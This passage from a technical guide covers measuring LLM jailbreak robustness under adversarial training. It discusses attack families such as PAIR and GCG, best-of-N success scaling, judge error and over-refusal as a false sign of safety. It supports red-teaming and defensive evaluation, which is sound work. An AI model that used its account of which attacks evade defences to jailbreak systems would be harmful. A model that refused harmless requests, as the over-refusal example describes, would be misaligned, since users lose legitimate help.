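A fresh attacker that never succeeds can't learn, so its final ASR of 0% is weak evidence that the model is robust. In *Peer Pressure*, for example, the untrained attackers' rewrites almost never worked, and training stalled. The developers first had to teach the attacker six families of tactics. After that, 41% of its attempts in training conditions stayed on topic and drew a harmful answer. Developers can give every fresh attacker the same preparation against the undefended model before its test.

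### Hold out whole families of attack

If developers hold out only some prompts, the test contains new wordings of tricks the defender was already trained on. To test for anything broader, they have to keep entire families of attacks, such as persuasion, translation or nonsense suffixes, out of training. With five families, they could train five defenders, each on four families, and test each on the family left out of its training. To use less compute, they could instead set aside two families permanently, one for choosing the best round and one for measuring the final result. If they used the same family for both, the chosen round would look better than it is.

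*Risk Under Pressure* illustrates how much the choice of family matters. It compares Qwen3 4B with SafeRL, a version further trained with reinforcement learning on hostile prompts in ordinary language. The figures are the ASR per behaviour on HarmBench within ten queries.

| Attack | Qwen3 4B | SafeRL version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (ordinary language) | 98% | 75% |
| JailBroken (fixed templates) | 86% | 83% |
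| GCG (nonsense suffixes) | 36% | 67% |

A test with PAIR alone would show a clear gain, but GCG became almost twice as effective after the training. The paper attributes this to the mismatch between GCG's suffixes and the training prompts. Only a test with a family of attacks unlike those used in training could have revealed this loss. The comparison involves one pair of models, so the size of the effect might differ elsewhere.

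### Success over repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and each has an ASR of *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose a round of training cuts *p* from 4% to 1%.

| ASR per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 34% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The attacker's chance of success falls by 75% for a single attempt, by about 36% over 100 attempts and by almost nothing over 1,000. The attacker now needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success, up from 17.

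Attempts are seldom independent, so a formula that assumes they are can overstate or understate the risk. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on 2% of behaviours and never on the rest. The average ASR per attempt is 1%, from which the formula gives 63% of behaviours broken after 100 attempts, but the true figure is only 2%. The formula also overstates the risk from an attacker that sends 100 rewordings of one idea, because the attempts tend to fail together. It understates the risk from an attacker that learns from each reply, because later attempts are more likely to succeed.

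*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the success probability varies between behaviours according to a Beta distribution. After many attempts *N*, the share of behaviours still unbroken is then roughly proportional to *N*^(−α), where α depends on how many behaviours are very hard to break. If α is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the unbroken share. Using 100 attempts per behaviour, the method predicted the ASR after 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

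In their data, random alterations of the text did worse against GPT-4.1-mini than a trained attacker called ADV-LLM on one attempt, but better by the fifteenth. The ranking of two defenders could reverse in the same way, so comparing them at one attempt doesn't settle which is safer at 15. However, the Beta model assumes that enough attempts would elicit every behaviour, so it can't be used to prove that some can never be elicited.

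Developers who have already made many attempts can estimate the risk for smaller budgets without further testing. If *s* of *m* sampled attempts on a behaviour succeeded, the expected chance of a success within *n* of them is

$$1-\binom{m-s}{n}\Big/\binom{m}{n}$$

Limbach and colleagues prefer this formula because putting the observed rate *s*/*m* into the simpler one gives estimates that are too low on average. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success within 50 attempts is 75% by their formula and 64% by the simpler one.

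### Success for a given amount of computation

Attempts also differ in how much compute they take. In one step, GCG evaluates 128 candidate suffixes, while JailBroken only fills in a template. *Risk Under Pressure* compares attacks by counting floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Running a model takes about 2 × its number of parameters × the number of tokens, and the total includes the attacker model, the target and the judge.

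The paper summarises each curve of risk against computation by the amount of computation needed to break half of the behaviours and by the average risk an attacker gains per unit of computation. For PAIR, the first measure rose 43%, from 31.3 trillion operations per request on Qwen3 4B to 44.8 trillion on the SafeRL version. However, the two curves crossed, because PAIR was more effective against the SafeRL version with very little computation and more effective against the original with more. A developer who tested with only one amount of computation could therefore have reported either model as the safer one, depending on the amount chosen.

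These figures cover at most ten queries and three standard attacks, none of them adapted to a particular defence, so they may understate what a determined attacker could do. Models of different sizes are also hard to compare, because each query to a larger model takes more compute even if the model is no harder to fool. This isn't normally a problem when comparing successive rounds of one defender, since the model usually stays the same size.

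A curve can also help to distinguish a defender that slows an attack from one that limits it. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fitted results for four attacks with

$$\text{score}(B)=a+b\,(1-e^{-cB})$$

where *B* is the computation spent. The score starts at *a* and levels off at *a* + *b*, at a speed set by *c*. Halving *c* means that an attacker must spend twice as much for the same score. Lowering *b* keeps the score down however much the attacker spends, at least with that method. Their paper labels this score "ASR", but it is a judge's average rating from 1 to 10, not a share of successes.

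Expected Volume Under the Surface (EVUS), from Limbach and colleagues, accounts for both severity and the number of attempts. For each behaviour, they average the expected success rate over every possible threshold for counting an answer as harmful and every number of attempts up to the budget. This equals the expected score of the most harmful answer among *n* attempts, averaged over all values of *n* up to the budget.

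Suppose four attempts produce answers that each score 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, the ASR is zero and EVUS is 0.49. If instead one answer scores 0.51 and the other three score zero, the ASR is 100% and EVUS is 0.32. The ASR is therefore higher in the case where the attacker gets less help.

EVUS also has limits, since it counts attempts rather than computation, depends on the judge's scores, and becomes less sensitive at large budgets. With 1,024 attempts and harmful answers that score 0.75, cutting the success rate per attempt from 10% to 1% lowers EVUS only from 0.74 to 0.68. A further cut to 0.1% lowers it to 0.28. Limbach and colleagues used EVUS while developing their attack and reported their main results as ASR. Publishing the full curve is safer than relying on any single number.

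### Refusals and lost ability

A defender that refuses more requests of every kind will look stronger in nearly every test described so far. Suppose training makes a model refuse half of all requests regardless of content. Its ASR per attempt falls from 40% to 20% against old attackers, fresh attackers and held-out attack families. The share of harmless requests it answers also halves, from 98% to 49%, but only a test that includes harmless requests can detect that drop.

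The harmless requests used to test for over-refusal should resemble the attacks. If the attacker relied on fiction, as CHASE's did, the test should include harmless requests that involve fiction. A useful control is to instruct the original model to be more cautious until it refuses the same share of harmless requests as the trained model. If its attack success rate is then just as low, the training has only made the model more cautious. Tava allowed refusals of harmless requests to rise by at most five percentage points, which at least prevents a large increase in refusals from being mistaken for a real gain.

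Losing ability can also make a model seem more robust than it is, as may have happened in CHASE, so developers should repeat ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning in every round. For prompt injection, He and colleagues measure how many of the user's tasks the agent completes on clean material and under attack. An agent that abandons every contaminated task would have an attack success rate of zero but complete none of the user's tasks under attack.

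### Check the judge in every round

With many attempts, even an accurate judge can make a perfect defender look weak. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, it will record at least one false success within 100 attempts on 63% of behaviours. A perfect judge would give the same figure for a defender with a true ASR of 1% per attempt.

For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases (22%), although its text swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate when scored by the judge but the lowest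 after correction for false alarms.

This was a harder test than judges usually face, because every answer in it had already been convincing enough for one judge to flag. People labelled none of the unflagged answers, so the study can't estimate how much harm judges miss. It also did not include adversarially trained defenders, whose unusual answers might confuse judges further. Judges in the study often made the same mistakes, so a second automatic judge is a weak check.

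In a human check, Limbach and colleagues found that judges could overstate the attack success rate by up to 213%, to more than three times the true figure. They correct for this by estimating the judge's precision *q*, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. If the judge flags *K* answers for a behaviour, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*. With a precision of 50%, one flagged answer gives a 50% chance of a real success and four give 94%. The correction assumes the judge's mistakes are independent, which is not true if the judge consistently misjudges a whole topic.

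A better audit samples both flagged and unflagged answers from every round and has people label them without knowing the round. This gives the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), once the developers weight the two samples by their actual shares. They can then reverse the relation between true and expected ASR:

$$\text{true ASR per attempt}\approx\frac{\text{measured ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

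If a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes, a measured attack success rate of 9.25% corrects to 5%. The judge's error rates need to be estimated again in each round, because training changes how the defender writes and so may change how often the judge is wrong.

### Repeat the runs and give intervals

In the invented case, the fresh attackers' ASR fell from 50% to 45%. With 200 independent attempts against each defender, the 95% interval for that change runs from a 5-point rise to a 15-point drop, so the true gain could be substantial or nonexistent. With 2,000 attempts each, the interval runs from a 2-point drop to an 8-point drop, so the developers can be fairly sure that the gain is real but small.

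Attacks on the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent makes a confidence interval too narrow. Tava calculated intervals by repeatedly drawing behaviours at random, keeping all eight attacks on each behaviour together. These intervals account for the choice of behaviours but not for chance differences between training runs, which can only be measured by doing more runs. Tava's three runs ended with very similar losses of variety, so that result is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

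In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava ran each version once. For much of the middle of training, the co-trained attacker's attack success rate was 3 to 11 points below that of the attacker facing a frozen defender. Tava does not attribute this gap to the defender's training, because two runs of the same version might differ by as much.

Stopping when the results look good also biases them, so Tava calls the intervals in the three-run experiment nominal. Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the number of rounds in advance, or by leaving one test set unused until they have chosen the final defender.

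### Lessons from image classifiers

Research on image classifiers had the same problem some years earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine newly published defences and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attackers usually find a damaging change to an image by following the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the network's error. These seven defences made the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness or a step that has no gradient, so standard attacks failed even though damaging changes still existed. With attacks designed around the obstacle, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

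They also listed warning signs, such as an attack with no access to the network doing better than one with full access. The IHO results show something similar. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an extra content filter, an attacker trained directly on the system succeeded on 85.0% of behaviours, while one trained on a less robust Qwen model succeeded on 92.5%. The difference is small, but Limbach and colleagues suspect that the Qwen model gave its attacker more successes to learn from. When an attacker trained on another model beats one trained on the target, the direct attacker's ASR probably underestimates the risk.

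*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that as adversarial training continued, image classifiers kept improving on attacked versions of their training images, but their robustness on new images peaked and then declined. Stopping near the peak matched the gains from nearly all the more elaborate methods that researchers had proposed by then. This is a reason to use held-out attacks to choose among the language models from different rounds, instead of assuming that the last one is the best.

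The analogy has limits. Robust overfitting is a failure on new images under a familiar kind of attack, whereas a defender fitted to its attacker fails against new kinds of attack, so stopping early may not help. Image researchers can also state exactly which changes an attacker may make, but nobody can list every way to disguise a request. They can compare defences reliably using a standard suite of attacks called AutoAttack. Limbach and colleagues argue that language models have no equivalent yet, and propose IHO as a step towards one. An image label is also either right or wrong, while someone has to judge whether a written answer would help a criminal.

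### From pattern to test

| Observed pattern | Likely causes | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| ASR against the loop's attacker falls each round | A better defender, or a fit to that attacker | Train a fresh attacker against every defender at equal budget |
| ASR stays flat near zero | A secure defender, or an exhausted attacker | Run the attacker on the original model, then prepare and train a fresh one |
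| Old attacks start to work again | The defender has forgotten earlier lessons | Test every attacker against every defender |
| Stored prompts fail, but reworded ones work | The defender recognises particular wordings | Let an attacker from the same family adapt to the defender |
| Familiar families fail, but others work | The training attacks were too narrow | Keep whole families out of training |
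| ASR and answers to harmless requests both fall | Over-refusal | Compare with the original model at the same refusal rate |
| ASR and ordinary test scores both fall | Lost ability | Compare ordinary ability and the quality of harmful answers in each round |
| ASR is low for one attempt and high for 100 | Rare failures, or false alarms by the judge | Have people label flagged and unflagged answers |
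| The safer of two defenders changes with the budget | Success rises at different speeds | Plot ASR against attempts and computation |
| A late round gains only a few points | A small real gain, or chance | Repeat the training and calculate intervals over behaviours |
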